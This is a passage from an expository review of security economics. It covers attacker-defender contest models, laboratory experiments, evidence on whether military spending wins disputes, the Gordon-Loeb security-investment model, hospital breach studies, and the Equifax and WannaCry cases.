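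The defender can counter by detecting the attacker during those failures, removing it and repairing the damage. In Lohn's example, 100,000 separate attackers face 15 defenses. Each defense takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection. The probability that any attacker gets through undetected is under 5 percent. Doubling the number of defenses cuts it to around one in a hundred million. Lohn emphasizes that the number of attackers matters much less, since doubling it only about doubles a small risk. But if the chance of detection falls from 5 percent to 2.5, his formula makes a breach practically certain.

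Lohn's model therefore favors defenders, though not because they spend more in total. A defender who watches fifteen defenses well is nearly safe from a hundred thousand attackers, but is not safe at all when watching them half as well. Lohn also warns that each added defense may slow people's work or annoy them, which would limit how many a company is willing to add.

### Why most weak targets go unharmed

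Most internet users have weak points in their security, yet a majority appear unharmed each year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this is because an attacker who targets people in bulk must make a profit on average. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, so knowing the name may occasionally open a bank account. Suppose that this works on one person in 10,000 and yields $1,000. The average gain is ten cents per person, which is less than it costs to find out a stranger's dog's name. A thief who relied on this trick would lose money, even though some accounts are vulnerable to it.

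A mass attacker's income depends on how many people fall for the attack, so defending against it is a sum-of-efforts problem, in which the defenders' total effort matters. Each user who picks a better password makes the attack slightly less profitable.

Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that with two billion users online, even two million attackers would each have a thousand users to target, so few users can face a persistent attacker of their own. Attackers can reach more people with scalable attacks, such as mass email, whose cost barely rises with the number of recipients. But these are a minority of attack types, and they alert defenders and rival criminals. For any attack that requires work on each victim, the attacker must be able to pick out profitable victims without much effort. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker must succeed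 once in 20 tries to cover its costs, it needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. Herley compares this with mammograms, where a positive result is about 14 times as common among patients with cancer as among those without it. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that targeted attackers need value to be both easy to see and concentrated among a few victims.

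This explains well why poorly protected people usually escape, but it covers only crime for profit. A spy agency that wants one ministry's files does not need to break even on average. The costs assumed in the explanation can also change. Herley thought that turning access into money was the hard part, and mentioned ransomware as one possible way to do it, which works best on people without good backups. Ransomware has since become a large criminal business. Cheaper research on each victim would have a similar effect. If software could find the dog's name for five cents, the attack in the example would make money even if nobody's defenses changed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that AI may help attackers pick out vulnerable and lucrative targets, but that it probably would not improve much on the scanning tools they already have.

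One potential victim's security spending can also affect the others. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* includes a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker hits only the least protected player. A player can then avoid the attack by being slightly better protected than someone else, so money spent on outdoing a neighbor moves the attack without stopping it. Players in the study can also divide their money between protection, which may help everyone, and self-insurance, such as backups, which helps only the owner.

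### Contests between people in the laboratory

Economists have tested parts of this theory on volunteers playing for money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the three rules in games where defenders contributed in turn and there was no attacker. Free-riding closely matched the theory's predictions, being lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

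*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which 96 Purdue undergraduates played in pairs over four targets. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four. The attacker won a prize for taking at least one, worth 40 tokens in half the rounds and 80 in the other half. Both sides lost whatever they spent, and neither could spend more than the value of its own prize. Each student played 40 rounds, met a new opponent every round, and played both roles.

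The experimenters used two rules to decide who won each target. Under the lottery rule, each side's chance of winning equaled its share of the tokens spent on the target, which is the ratio formula with m = 1. Under the auction rule, the side that spent more tokens on the target always won it.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Defender's tokens per target | Attacker's tokens per target | Attacker won | Attacker struck at most one target |
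|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 19.4 | 4.4 | 51% | 54% |
| Lottery, 80 | 19.3 | 7.8 | 68% | 51% |
| Auction, 40 | 24.4 | 4.4 | 33% | 89% |
| Auction, 80 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 68% | 81% |

With the lottery rule and the small prize, defenders outspent attackers more than four to one but lost half the time. Clark and Konrad's formulas predict that attackers win 52 percent of the time with these prizes. Defenders facing the small prize won more often under the auction rule, partly because they spent more.

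Kovenock and colleagues point out that raising the attacker's prize is mathematically equivalent to lowering the cost of attacking, so the larger prize can represent a halving of attack costs. Attackers spent more and won about two-thirds of the rounds under both rules. Under the auction rule, defenders cut their spending by a third in response. They left all four targets undefended in 30 percent of rounds, compared with the 37.5 percent predicted by the theory.

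The attackers' choice of targets only partly fitted the theory. Under the auction rule, the best plan is to strike one target at random, since one win is enough and the defender has to guess where the attack will come. The students did this, or stayed out altogether, in more than 80 percent of rounds. Under the lottery rule, they should have spread their tokens over all four targets, but they did so in only 24 percent of rounds with the small prize and 32 percent with the large one. More than half the time they struck one target or none. Kovenock and colleagues suspect that concentrating on one target feels natural when one win is enough. Doing so may have lowered the students' earnings. With the small prize, and leaving out rounds of extreme overspending, attackers who struck one target earned an average of 3.8 tokens, against 6.7 for those who struck all four. The gap almost disappears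 when those rounds are included.

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta tested the Colonel Blotto game with unequal budgets in 2013. When the larger force on a battlefield always won it, poorer players abandoned some battlefields and richer players covered all of them, much as Roberson's theory predicts. When the ratio formula decided the winner, both sides tended to spread their money evenly. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010) described the results of an early version of this work as supporting all the major theoretical predictions.

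An attacker can often strike targets one at a time and stop once it gets in. Cary Deck and Roman Sheremeta's *Fight or Flight?* (2012) presents a siege game with this structure. In theory, the defender either gives up at once or fights every battle equally hard, while the attacker's assaults weaken over time. In the laboratory, as predicted, defenders survived more often when their prize was larger and less often when there were more battles. But they gave up less often than predicted, and both sides fought harder toward the end.

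In a 2016 experiment, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues used 276 people in 92 contests between three attackers and three defenders. Each person decided how much of an endowment to contribute, and if the attackers contributed more in total, they took what the defenders had left. This is a sum-of-efforts contest on both sides, and the larger total wins under the rules, so the experiment is about what makes people spend. Defenders contributed more, coordinated better and survived about 70 percent of attacks. When group members decided one after another instead of all at once, the attackers coordinated better and their success rate doubled.

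These games can show how people behave once the rule of the contest is fixed. The experimenters chose the rules, so the results cannot show whether a real company network works like the lottery, the auction or neither. The Purdue students earned $25 on average, including a $20 participation fee, so the 40 rounds were worth about $5. With so little money at stake, they could afford to spend extra just to win, which may be one reason both sides spent more than the theory recommends in every version of the game. Companies answer to shareholders, so they may be less free to overspend by as much.

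The students' habit of picking one target is also a poor guide to how professional attackers behave, because professionals have years to discover that spreading out works better and can use software to try every target. If the lottery rule is closer to reality, such attackers would do better than the students did with the same money. The direction of the effects is easier to trust than their size because it held under both rules. When attacking became more worthwhile, attackers won more often, even against defenders who still outspent them by two to one or more.

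## Do richer states win wars and disputes?

In the laboratory contests, the experimenters knew both budgets and chose the rule that turned spending into a result. Nobody knows which rule applies to states, but political scientists have compiled records of states' resources and disputes since 1816, which include many cases of a richer side facing a poorer one. Some researchers find that resources predict the winner about as well as a coin flip, while others find that resources matter more than anything else they can measure.

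### How political scientists measure a state's resources

Most of this work relies on data from the Correlates of War project, a research program on the causes of war. Its Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, covers six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The index is the average of a state's shares of the world total for each quantity. A state with 10 percent of the world's people, 10 percent of its city dwellers, 20 percent of its steel production, 15 percent of its energy use, 5 percent of its soldiers and 30 percent of its military spending has a CINC score of 0.15.

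Researchers compare two states by dividing one state's score by the sum of both. A state scoring 0.15 against a rival scoring 0.05 has a capability ratio of 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. This is the ratio form of the contest success function with m = 1, so the stronger state would win three times out of four if wars followed that formula and CINC measured what matters. Only one of CINC's six parts is military spending. The project also rates the quality of its sources for population, steel and energy but not for soldiers or military spending, so users can't easily tell how reliable the most relevant figures are.

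The results come from the project's list of militarized interstate disputes, episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The list ranges from world wars to the seizure of a fishing boat, and most of the disputes end without a winner.

### Evidence that resources predict little

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004), a book about why armies win and lose battles, concluded that the standard measures of capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting military results. In the ratio form, if the odds were even at every level of advantage, m would be 0 and spending would have no effect. Soldiers also use a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, but according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), nobody had found evidence to support it.

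Biddle thought the missing factor was force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has. Troops who spread out, use cover and coordinate with their own artillery can survive fire that would destroy a larger army in the open. According to a 2005 review of *Military Power*, he gave force employment as big a role as the size of the armies and the quality of their technology. The Dupuy Institute notes that he also called the predictive record of earlier work on skill and morale poor.

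Force employment depends partly on money, because training costs money. Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reports that scholars had turned to democracy, Western culture and good relations between soldiers and politicians to explain military results that budgets could not account for. The political scientist Michael Beckley rejected those explanations and argued that economic development makes armies effective, because countries with higher incomes per person can train soldiers better and keep complicated equipment working.

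Great-power wars are too rare to settle the question. Suppose the side with the larger military budget won six of nine such wars. If budgets had no effect, the bigger spender would still win six or more about 25 percent of the time. If the bigger spender had an 80 percent chance of winning each war, it would win six or fewer about 26 percent of the time. That record would therefore fit both assumptions about equally well.

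There are far more disputes than great-power wars, so they allow a better test. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the capability ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how disputes end. This is partly because most disputes end in stalemate, so a forecaster who knew nothing about the two states could do fairly well by giving the same high chance of stalemate every time. Knowing the ratio hardly improves that forecast.

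They then used machine learning on the same data. Their algorithms learned which combinations of the six quantities had gone with victory, defeat and stalemate, instead of averaging the quantities with equal weights. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted results an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio, though ten times a very small improvement can still leave most results unexplained. But if the same data can predict results so much better, some of the ratio's failure comes from how it adds resources up, and its near-chance predictions don't show that resources are irrelevant.

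Beckley objected that the score is built from the outcomes it is supposed to predict. A measure of power should show who is stronger before we know who won, and a score fitted to past winners will match them partly by construction. Carroll and Kenkel can answer that they tested predictions on disputes the algorithms had not seen, and that replacing the ratio with their score usually improved predictions for new cases in 18 other studies. That reply deals with the worry about overfitting, but the score still does not explain why one side wins, and it gives no simple rule, such as "the bigger budget wins," that would carry over from states to banks or hackers.

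### Gross and net resources

Standard measures of a country's power count its gross resources. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley proposed subtracting what the country needs to feed, police and protect its own people. A poor country with a billion people can have a huge economy and army but little to spare for a contest with another state, because most of its output keeps its population alive and many of its soldiers keep order at home.

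Nobody has records of net resources covering two centuries, so Beckley approximated them by multiplying gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, by GDP per head. If two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, but one has 100 million people and the other has 10 million, the smaller country's GDP per head is ten times higher, and so is its score. Beckley found that this measure identified the winners of wars and disputes more often than GDP or CINC did.

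Beckley's historical cases show where the gross measures go wrong. Britain won the First Opium War, which began in 1839, although China's economy was much larger. CINC ranked the Soviet Union above the United States from the early 1970s until the last years of the Cold War, because the Soviet Union made a great deal of steel and kept a very large army. On Beckley's measure the United States led throughout. The Soviet case is less clear-cut because the two superpowers never fought each other directly. It supports Beckley only if the Soviet collapse counts as a defeat, and historians give several reasons for the collapse besides a shortage of resources.

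Multiplying by income per head is also a crude way to subtract costs. It might work because rich countries have more to spare, as Beckley argues, or because they have better schools, engineers and officers. If better officers explain it, his result is closer to Biddle's view than it looks and is weaker evidence about the effect of a larger budget.

Errol Henderson and Reşat Bayer (2013), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, compared wealth, democracy and military capabilities as explanations of who wins wars, and found that relative capabilities had the strongest effect. This can be reconciled with Biddle's coin-flip finding because a factor can have a stronger effect than its rivals and still leave most outcomes unexplained. A second reason is that Henderson and Bayer studied wars, in which states commit much more of what they have than in smaller disputes. The leading economies put between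 30 and 60 percent of their national income into the First World War and up to 70 percent into the Second. In a typical dispute, a state risks a few ships or battalions, so its total resources are a poor guide to the force its opponent faces.

Mark Souva (2023) built an index from the weapons that each state held in each year since 1865, and it accounted for the results of conflicts better than CINC did. Wealth that a state has not yet turned into weapons seems to matter less, at least when the fighting is short.

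### Using commodity prices as luck

All these studies compare states that differ in many ways besides money. A badly governed state may be both poor and bad at fighting, and a state that expects to be attacked will raise its military budget, which is one of the statistical traps described at the start. The ideal test of whether money itself helps would give money to randomly chosen states during their disputes.

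*Who Wins Wars?* (Federle, Rohner and Schularick, 2025) uses changes in world commodity prices to study 742 disputes between pairs of countries from 1977 to 2013. When the price of oil rises, oil exporters gain income and oil importers lose it, and in most cases neither country caused the change. For each dispute, the paper takes what each country exported and imported in the year before the dispute began, and calculates how much the country gained or lost on that trade from price changes during the dispute. It then divides that gain or loss by the country's GDP and subtracts the opponent's figure.

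Suppose a country's net oil exports are worth 20 percent of its GDP and its opponent's net oil imports are worth 4 percent of its own. If the oil price rises by half during a one-year dispute, the exporter gains 10 points of GDP and the importer loses 2. The exporter's relative windfall is 12 points.

The wars between Libya and Chad illustrate the idea. Libya depended on oil exports, and the oil price surged around the Iranian revolution of 1979. During the first war, Libya's cumulative windfall over the years of fighting was 143 percent of its GDP, while Chad's was close to zero, and Libya won. After Saudi Arabia drove the price down in 1986, Libya could no longer pay cash for Soviet weapons, and it lost in 1987. Federle and colleagues treat the case only as an illustration, because a single example can suggest a correlation at best.

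The statistical analysis scores each dispute as a loss, a draw or a win. The main version compares disputes between the same two countries at different times, so permanent differences between them, such as size or geography, can't produce the result. It also adjusts for anything that affected all countries in a given year. A relative windfall of 10 points of GDP raised the chance of moving up one step, from losing to drawing or from drawing to winning, by 3.2 percentage points. This estimate uses 596 disputes, because it excludes pairs of countries with only one dispute and a few cases with missing data. With all 742 disputes and no adjustments, the gain is 2.5 points.

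| Disputes included | Number | Gain from a 10-point windfall, in percentage points | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without adjustments | 742 | 2.5 | 0.9 to 4.0 |
| Same countries compared over time | 596 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 4.9 |
| Same, leaving out wins by concession | 562 | 3.7 | 2.1 to 5.3 |
| Same, only where a state used force | 328 | 3.9 | 2.1 to 5.8 |
| Same, only goods in which the two countries had under 1 percent of world trade | 596 | 3.1 | −0.3 to 6.4 |

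The last row deals with the possibility that war changes prices, as fighting between two oil producers might. The estimate hardly moves, but its range widens to include zero. Federle and colleagues reassigned the windfalls at random among the disputes a thousand times, and only one run produced an effect as large as the real one. So there is good evidence that extra money helps.

Windfalls have a small effect compared with everything else that decides a dispute. In the simplest version of the analysis, they explain about 2 percent of the variation in results. A typical difference in windfalls was about 17 percentage points of GDP, a very large sum for any government, and by the main estimate it changes the chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. Carroll and Kenkel can find that resources barely predict the outcomes of disputes while Federle and colleagues find that money helps to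 win them, because a real effect can be too small to make a good forecast.

The comparison over time shows that Libya did better against Chad when Libya had more money than usual. It doesn't show that a country with ten times its rival's budget will win, because the method removes permanent differences between the two countries, including lasting gaps in wealth.

Only about ten of the 742 disputes (1.4 percent) were wars, meaning that they reached the project's threshold of a thousand military deaths. In 58 percent, a state used force short of war, such as a clash, a blockade or a seizure. In 37 percent it only displayed force, for example by mobilizing troops, and in 4 percent it only made a threat. The effect was somewhat larger when Federle and colleagues left out the threats and displays, which suggests that it does not come from the mildest cases. But ten wars are too few for a separate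 estimate, and the average dispute lasted 119 days.

### From a windfall to a military budget

Federle and colleagues measured how much windfall income countries spend on their militaries by comparing budgets after good and bad price changes. In years of conflict, each extra dollar of windfall income was associated with about 56 cents more government revenue and about 9 cents more military spending. In years of peace, military spending rose by less than 2 cents.

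From this, Federle and colleagues derived a much larger estimate for military spending. If about a tenth of a windfall reaches the military, a windfall of 10 points of GDP buys 1 extra point of military spending. If that point produces the whole 3.2-point gain, 10 extra points of military spending would raise the chance of winning by about 32 points. They state that this assumes money affects victory only through the military budget.

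The assumption is doubtful because a government with extra income can also pay allies, import food, avoid borrowing or hold out longer before it makes concessions. If any of these help it win, the military budget accounts for less of the effect and 32 is too high. Most disputes are short, which makes this more likely. A government can buy ammunition and fuel within 119 days, but it can rarely order and receive tanks or train pilots in that time. Souva's finding about weapons stocks also supports this, since states in short disputes fight mostly with what they already own.

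The figure is also imprecise. The 95 percent range for the share of a windfall that reaches the military is about 1 to 17 cents per dollar. At 17 cents, 10 extra points of military spending would raise the chance of victory by about 19 points, but at 1 cent they would raise it by more than 100, which is impossible. Federle and colleagues also measured the effects on budgets and on results separately, so they did not show that the states whose military budgets grew were the ones that went on to win.

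### A much smaller estimate

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied military budgets directly. They used a different list of conflicts, which includes any that involve a government and cause at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Most of these are civil wars. About 30 percent of the conflicts have a clear winner on record, which left roughly 200 cases of a state winning or losing.

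In these data, a 12 percent larger military budget goes with a 0.52 percent higher chance of victory. States won 61 percent of the time on average, so that is a rise from 61 percent to about 61.3 percent. Doubling the budget would add about 2 percentage points, and multiplying it by ten would add between 6 and 7.

The two estimates must be put on the same scale to be compared. In Federle and colleagues' data, countries in conflict spent about 5 percent of GDP on their militaries, so a 12 percent increase is 0.6 percent of GDP. By their calculation, that would improve the odds of winning by about 1.9 percentage points, six times as much as Benmelech and Monteiro found.

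The smaller estimate is probably too low. It counts the state's own budget but not its enemy's, and rivals often respond by arming too. Both statistical traps also hide some of the effect, because threatened governments spend more and conflicts that a strong government deterred never appear in the data. Benmelech and Monteiro acknowledge the missing conflicts and tried to measure how much fighting military spending prevents. A 12 percent increase was associated with about a 2 percent lower risk of conflict ten years later, and increases of 12 percent every year for a decade with a risk about 8 percent lower. If deterrence is that weak, the missing conflicts can explain only part of the gap. But this estimate is biased too, since governments spend more when they expect war.

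Other errors could make spending look more effective than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro compare different countries, and states with large budgets usually also have better administration and more powerful allies, which may explain some of the small advantage that they attribute to spending.

Total spending can also be a worse guide to who wins in civil wars than in contests between states. A government nearly always spends far more than the rebels it fights, but it must protect roads, towns and police stations across a whole country, while the rebels choose where to strike. Its budget is spread thin, as in the models of many battlefields. The rebels may also care more about the result, because losing can mean death for them but only the loss of a province for the government.

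Money had a clearer effect on losses than on victory. When Benmelech and Monteiro compared participants in the same conflict, a state with a 12 percent larger budget suffered about 3.4 percent fewer battle deaths. But when all sides' combined spending was 12 percent higher, annual battle deaths were about 1.8 percent higher. Richer states lose fewer soldiers even when they do not win much more often, so whether the richer side wins again depends on whether winning means prevailing or keeping losses down.

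The contest formula shows roughly how weak the effect on victory is. In the ratio form, a small percentage increase in one side's budget raises its chance of winning by that percentage times m times p(1 − p), where p is its current chance. Benmelech and Monteiro's estimate implies that m is about 0.12. The larger estimate from commodity windfalls implies about 0.3, if a draw counts as half a win and the whole effect comes through the military budget. A side that outspends its opponent ten to one wins about 57 percent of the time if m is 0.12, and about two-thirds of the time if m is 0.3.

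Both estimates of m are far below 1, the value that the students at Purdue faced under the lottery rule. Errors in old budget figures and the absence of lopsided contests both push the estimates down, so the true value is probably higher. Under the formula, a tenfold lead in spending gives a state a 91 percent chance of winning only if m is 1, which is about eight times the smaller estimate and three times the larger one.

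## Company security budgets and breaches

Companies suffer breaches far more often than states fight wars, so their records offer more cases for judging whether spending works. Knowing how much a sensible company would spend helps us interpret those records. Gordon and Loeb (2002) gave the standard answer in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*.

Their company holds a set of information, such as a customer list, and already has some protection. If it spends nothing more, it faces a chance v of a breach that would cost it L. If it spends a further sum z, the chance falls to S(z, v), the breach function. The expected gain from spending z is

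[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no budget lowers it to zero. A company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. For two broad families of breach functions, they proved that the best budget is always below 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without that spending. A company with a 40 percent chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $4 million, so it should spend at most about $1.5 million.

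The best budget is often well below that ceiling. One function in the first family is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective each dollar is. Suppose a breach would cost a company $10 million, and the first $1 million of security spending halves the risk from 40 to 20 percent, saving $2 million in expected losses. Under this function, a second million would lower the risk only to 13 percent and save about $670,000, less than it costs. The company should spend $1 million and accept a 20 percent risk of a breach.

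In the second family, very exposed information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a company that could lose $400,000 should spend nothing extra if its chance of a breach is below about 10 percent, because the information is safe enough, or above about 70 percent, because protection would cost too much.

### What the 37 percent rule leaves out

The 37 percent ceiling depends on the shape of the breach function. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions for which the best budget approaches 50 percent of the expected loss, or nearly 100 percent once he relaxed a technical condition. In his examples, a limited sum removes nearly all of the risk, so additional spending remains worthwhile for longer. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, notes that the mathematicians Lelarge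 and Baryshnikov extended the 37 percent rule to many other functions. This does not answer Willemson's broader objection that there is no particular reason to think Gordon and Loeb's functions describe any real company.

The rule also counts only the company's own losses. If the breach in the example cost customers and business partners another $30 million, applying the same 37 percent to everyone's losses would raise the ceiling from $1.5 million to about $5.9 million. A company that ignores other people's losses can therefore spend the right amount for itself but far too little for society.

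A company's own losses may not be large either. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the cost of a cyber incident at about 0.4 percent of a firm's annual revenue, compared with perhaps 5 percent lost to fraud. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, that is $4 million. If its chance of an incident were 10 percent a year, the rule would justify spending less than $150,000 more on security.

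The largest omission in Gordon and Loeb's model is the attacker's response. The model holds the probability of an attack fixed, so spending changes how often attacks succeed but not how often hackers try. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, argued that hackers change their strategy in response to what a company buys. In their model, the company does best if it commits to its defenses before the hacker moves. If both move at once, a company that anticipates the hacker's strategy still does better than one that treats the hacker's effort as fixed, unless the second company's estimate of that effort is close to the truth. Learning from past attacks narrows the difference over time.

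A company's best security budget can be higher or lower when attackers react to its defenses. Strong defenses may send hackers who want money to easier targets, which makes each dollar spent on security worth more than the rule assumes. But in Bono's model of AI-assisted hacking, stronger defenses can also give the hacker a reason to invest more.

### Why bigger spenders can have more breaches

Suppose three companies each stand to lose $10 million and follow Gordon and Loeb's advice exactly, using the breach function from the example above.

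| Chance of a breach with no extra spending | Best extra budget | Chance of a breach after spending it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | 10% |
| 40% | $1 million | 20% |
| 90% | $2 million | 30% |

The third company's $2 million cut its risk by two-thirds, but a researcher who saw only the last two columns would find that each extra $1 million goes with 10 more percentage points of risk. This is the first of the two statistical traps described at the start, and it arises because companies at greater risk sensibly spend more.

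Several studies found the pattern in the table. Sen and Borle's *Estimating the Contextual Risk of Data Breach* (2015) found that more investment in IT security went with a higher risk of breaches, both within states and within industries. It suggests that organizations buy the wrong protection. Rice Business' *The Data Security Paradox* explains that companies may favor firewalls and antivirus software over administrative and physical controls, and that security software can itself contain flaws. That may be true, but the same correlation would appear if states and industries at higher risk spent more because of that risk.

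Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies each hospital had adopted. In 2005, each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach.

They then looked for an explanation in how hospitals use the security technology they buy. Some adopt it substantively, by building it into daily work, while others adopt it symbolically, to satisfy regulators or the public. Nobody can observe this difference directly, so they used a statistical method that sorts hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. Risk rose steeply in one group and stayed roughly flat after 2006 in the other. Hospitals in the first group tended to be smaller, older, run for profit and outside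 large hospital chains, which fits the idea that they adopted security symbolically.

Angst and colleagues conclude that security spending works over time for substantive adopters. Their estimates support a weaker claim, because even in that group more technology was not associated with a falling risk of breaches. The method also used breach records to divide adopters into "substantive" and "symbolic" groups, so one group was bound to do worse than the other. The label "symbolic" is a reasonable guess about why that group did worse.

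Size is another possible explanation, because their method used hospital size only to predict which group a hospital belonged to. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* reports that breached hospitals spent an average of $32 million on health IT capital, against $11 million at hospitals that were never breached. Breached hospitals averaged 349 beds, against 225, and 61 percent were teaching hospitals, against 7 percent. A large teaching hospital has more records to steal and more people who can open them, whatever it spends on security.

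### Studies that try to separate cause from effect

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied 2,386 US healthcare organizations from 2005 to 2009 with a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of breaches. They separated security bought before a breach from security bought in response to one, and adjusted for number of beds, teaching status and IT equipment.

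Each extra unit of spending before a breach was associated with a 4 percent lower rate of breaches (95 percent range roughly 1 to 7 percent). Spending after a breach made almost no difference. Where a legal mandate applied, the benefit of early spending shrank to about 1 percent per unit, possibly because organizations under a mandate buy what the law lists instead of studying their own risks. The effects were larger for whole states than for single organizations, which suggests that one hospital's defenses help others. In the "weakest target" game described earlier, by contrast, a player's protection only shifts the attack to a neighbor.

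Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, concluded that early spending protects patients better and costs hospitals less. Hospitals that buy security before they have to may also be better managed. Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for this kind of self-selection, which makes the evidence better than a raw comparison, but the correction is only as good as the data used for it. Other traits mattered far more than money. Even after the adjustments, teaching hospitals had more than twice the breach rate of others.

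Neither hospital study had data on actual security budgets. Angst and colleagues counted technologies, and Kwon and Johnson multiplied the technologies each organization used by typical prices and by its size. By either measure, a hospital that hired five skilled analysts would look no better protected than one that hired none. Leaving out staff may be an important omission. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 companies listed in the US for eight years, found that security measures alone may not prevent breaches and that companies need to combine them with greater awareness of threats and how to counter them.

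In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2022), Gandal, Moore and colleagues wrote that they knew of no econometric evidence that a company's investment in defenses makes an incident less likely. They attributed this to timing, since many companies invest after an incident. To get around this, they looked for something that leads companies to buy security for a reason unrelated to past attacks. They used Israeli companies' answers to survey questions about a cybersecurity directive.

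Suppose a directive leads half of a group of similar companies to install better defenses. If those companies then suffer fewer incidents than the rest, the defenses are the likely reason, because the companies bought them in response to the directive and not an earlier breach. This inference holds only if the directive affects incidents solely through the defenses. If the directive went mainly to companies that hackers already targeted more often, the comparison would make the defenses look less useful than they are.

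Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed this field and argued that simple statistical relationships give spurious results about security and harm. Researchers cannot measure a company's security directly, so they rely on visible signs, such as the products it has installed. Those signs also reflect how much the company has to protect and how many people want to attack it. Woods and Böhme add that looking only at harm "breeds fatalism", because researchers cannot tell from losses alone which defenses reduced them.

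### Insurance and world totals

Insurers could supply some of the missing evidence, since they can ask about a customer's defenses before a loss and see the claim afterward. The HIPAA Journal reported on a benchmarking study in which healthcare organizations that mainly follow the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a set of US government security guidelines, had lower premiums. But a premium reflects an insurer's forecast, and organizations that adopt a framework may be better run in other ways. Comparing claims from otherwise similar customers with and without a particular security control would give stronger evidence.

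In the same study, the organizations covered on average 86 percent of recommended practices for email protection but only 48 percent for medical devices connected to the network. A hospital can spend heavily on security overall and still leave a weak point for an intruder to use.

World totals are easier to find but harder to interpret. The research company Gartner projected that organizations and individuals worldwide would spend $213 billion on security in 2025. The ransomware counts mentioned earlier set records in 2023 and again in 2026. Angst and colleagues had already called it a paradox in 2017 that breaches were growing along with budgets.

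Comparing the two series can't show that defenders are losing. If breaches rise by 50 percent while the amount of business exposed to hackers doubles, breaches per dollar of exposed business fall by a quarter. Breach counts also depend on detection and disclosure. A company that buys monitoring tools finds intrusions it would have missed, and a new disclosure law makes public some breaches that companies would have kept quiet. Finally, spending affects the number of breaches, but breaches also lead companies to spend more, and nobody knows how many there would have been if companies had spent less. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) concludes that policymakers cannot say how secure the digital world is or which policies improve its security most.

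### Equifax and the software it forgot

The breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows how one neglected machine can lead to a breach even at a company with plenty of security staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes what happened, drawing on the congressional investigation. On March 6, 2017, the Apache organization announced a serious flaw in Struts, a free tool for building web applications. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, which sent the warning around the company and patched its systems within days, but missed one web application in an old part of its network. Chinese state hackers began attacking through that application on May 13, and Equifax did not notice until the end of July. The hackers took records on about 148 million Americans.

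Equifax had an executive in charge of security, an IT department and regular audits. An audit years before the breach had found eight deficiencies in how it handled patches. The auditors recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate inventory of equipment, but Equifax adopted neither before the breach. Patching depended on employees remembering which software ran where. Separate executives ran security and operations, and their teams communicated badly.

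The theory of security budgets assumes that a company spends its first dollars where they do the most good. Equifax could not do that because it didn't know what software it had. Updating one more application would have cost very little compared with the $380 million or more it later paid in compensation. A larger budget might have helped if some of it had gone to an inventory of that software. Spending it on stronger firewalls or more audits could have left the old application without an update.

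### Organizations that patch late

Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, who recount the Equifax case, call companies with such habits trailing-edge organizations. They cite 2025 government figures showing that only 32 percent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 percent had trained staff in security during the past year.

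The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much late patching can cost. WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, but hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked it. The US government attributed the attack to North Korea. The attackers did not have to pay for research into the flaw, because the US National Security Agency had known of it for years and outsiders had leaked the agency's exploit. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, while victims paid about $250,000 in ransom.

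Murphy and Stone argue that neglecting security has often been a reasonable risk because skilled hackers were scarce and most companies escaped their notice. They expect AI to make that risk less reasonable by doing much of the hackers' work and shortening the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on those who haven't installed it. They base this forecast on the costs of attacking and do not measure how many more attacks these companies now face.

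Gordon and Loeb's model shows how much such a change would matter. The first company in the table had a 10 percent chance of a breach, and its best choice was to spend nothing extra. If more frequent attacks raised that chance to 40 percent, its best budget would rise to $1 million. Companies usually raise their budgets sharply only after an attack succeeds, so many would still be spending nothing extra when the attacks began to increase.

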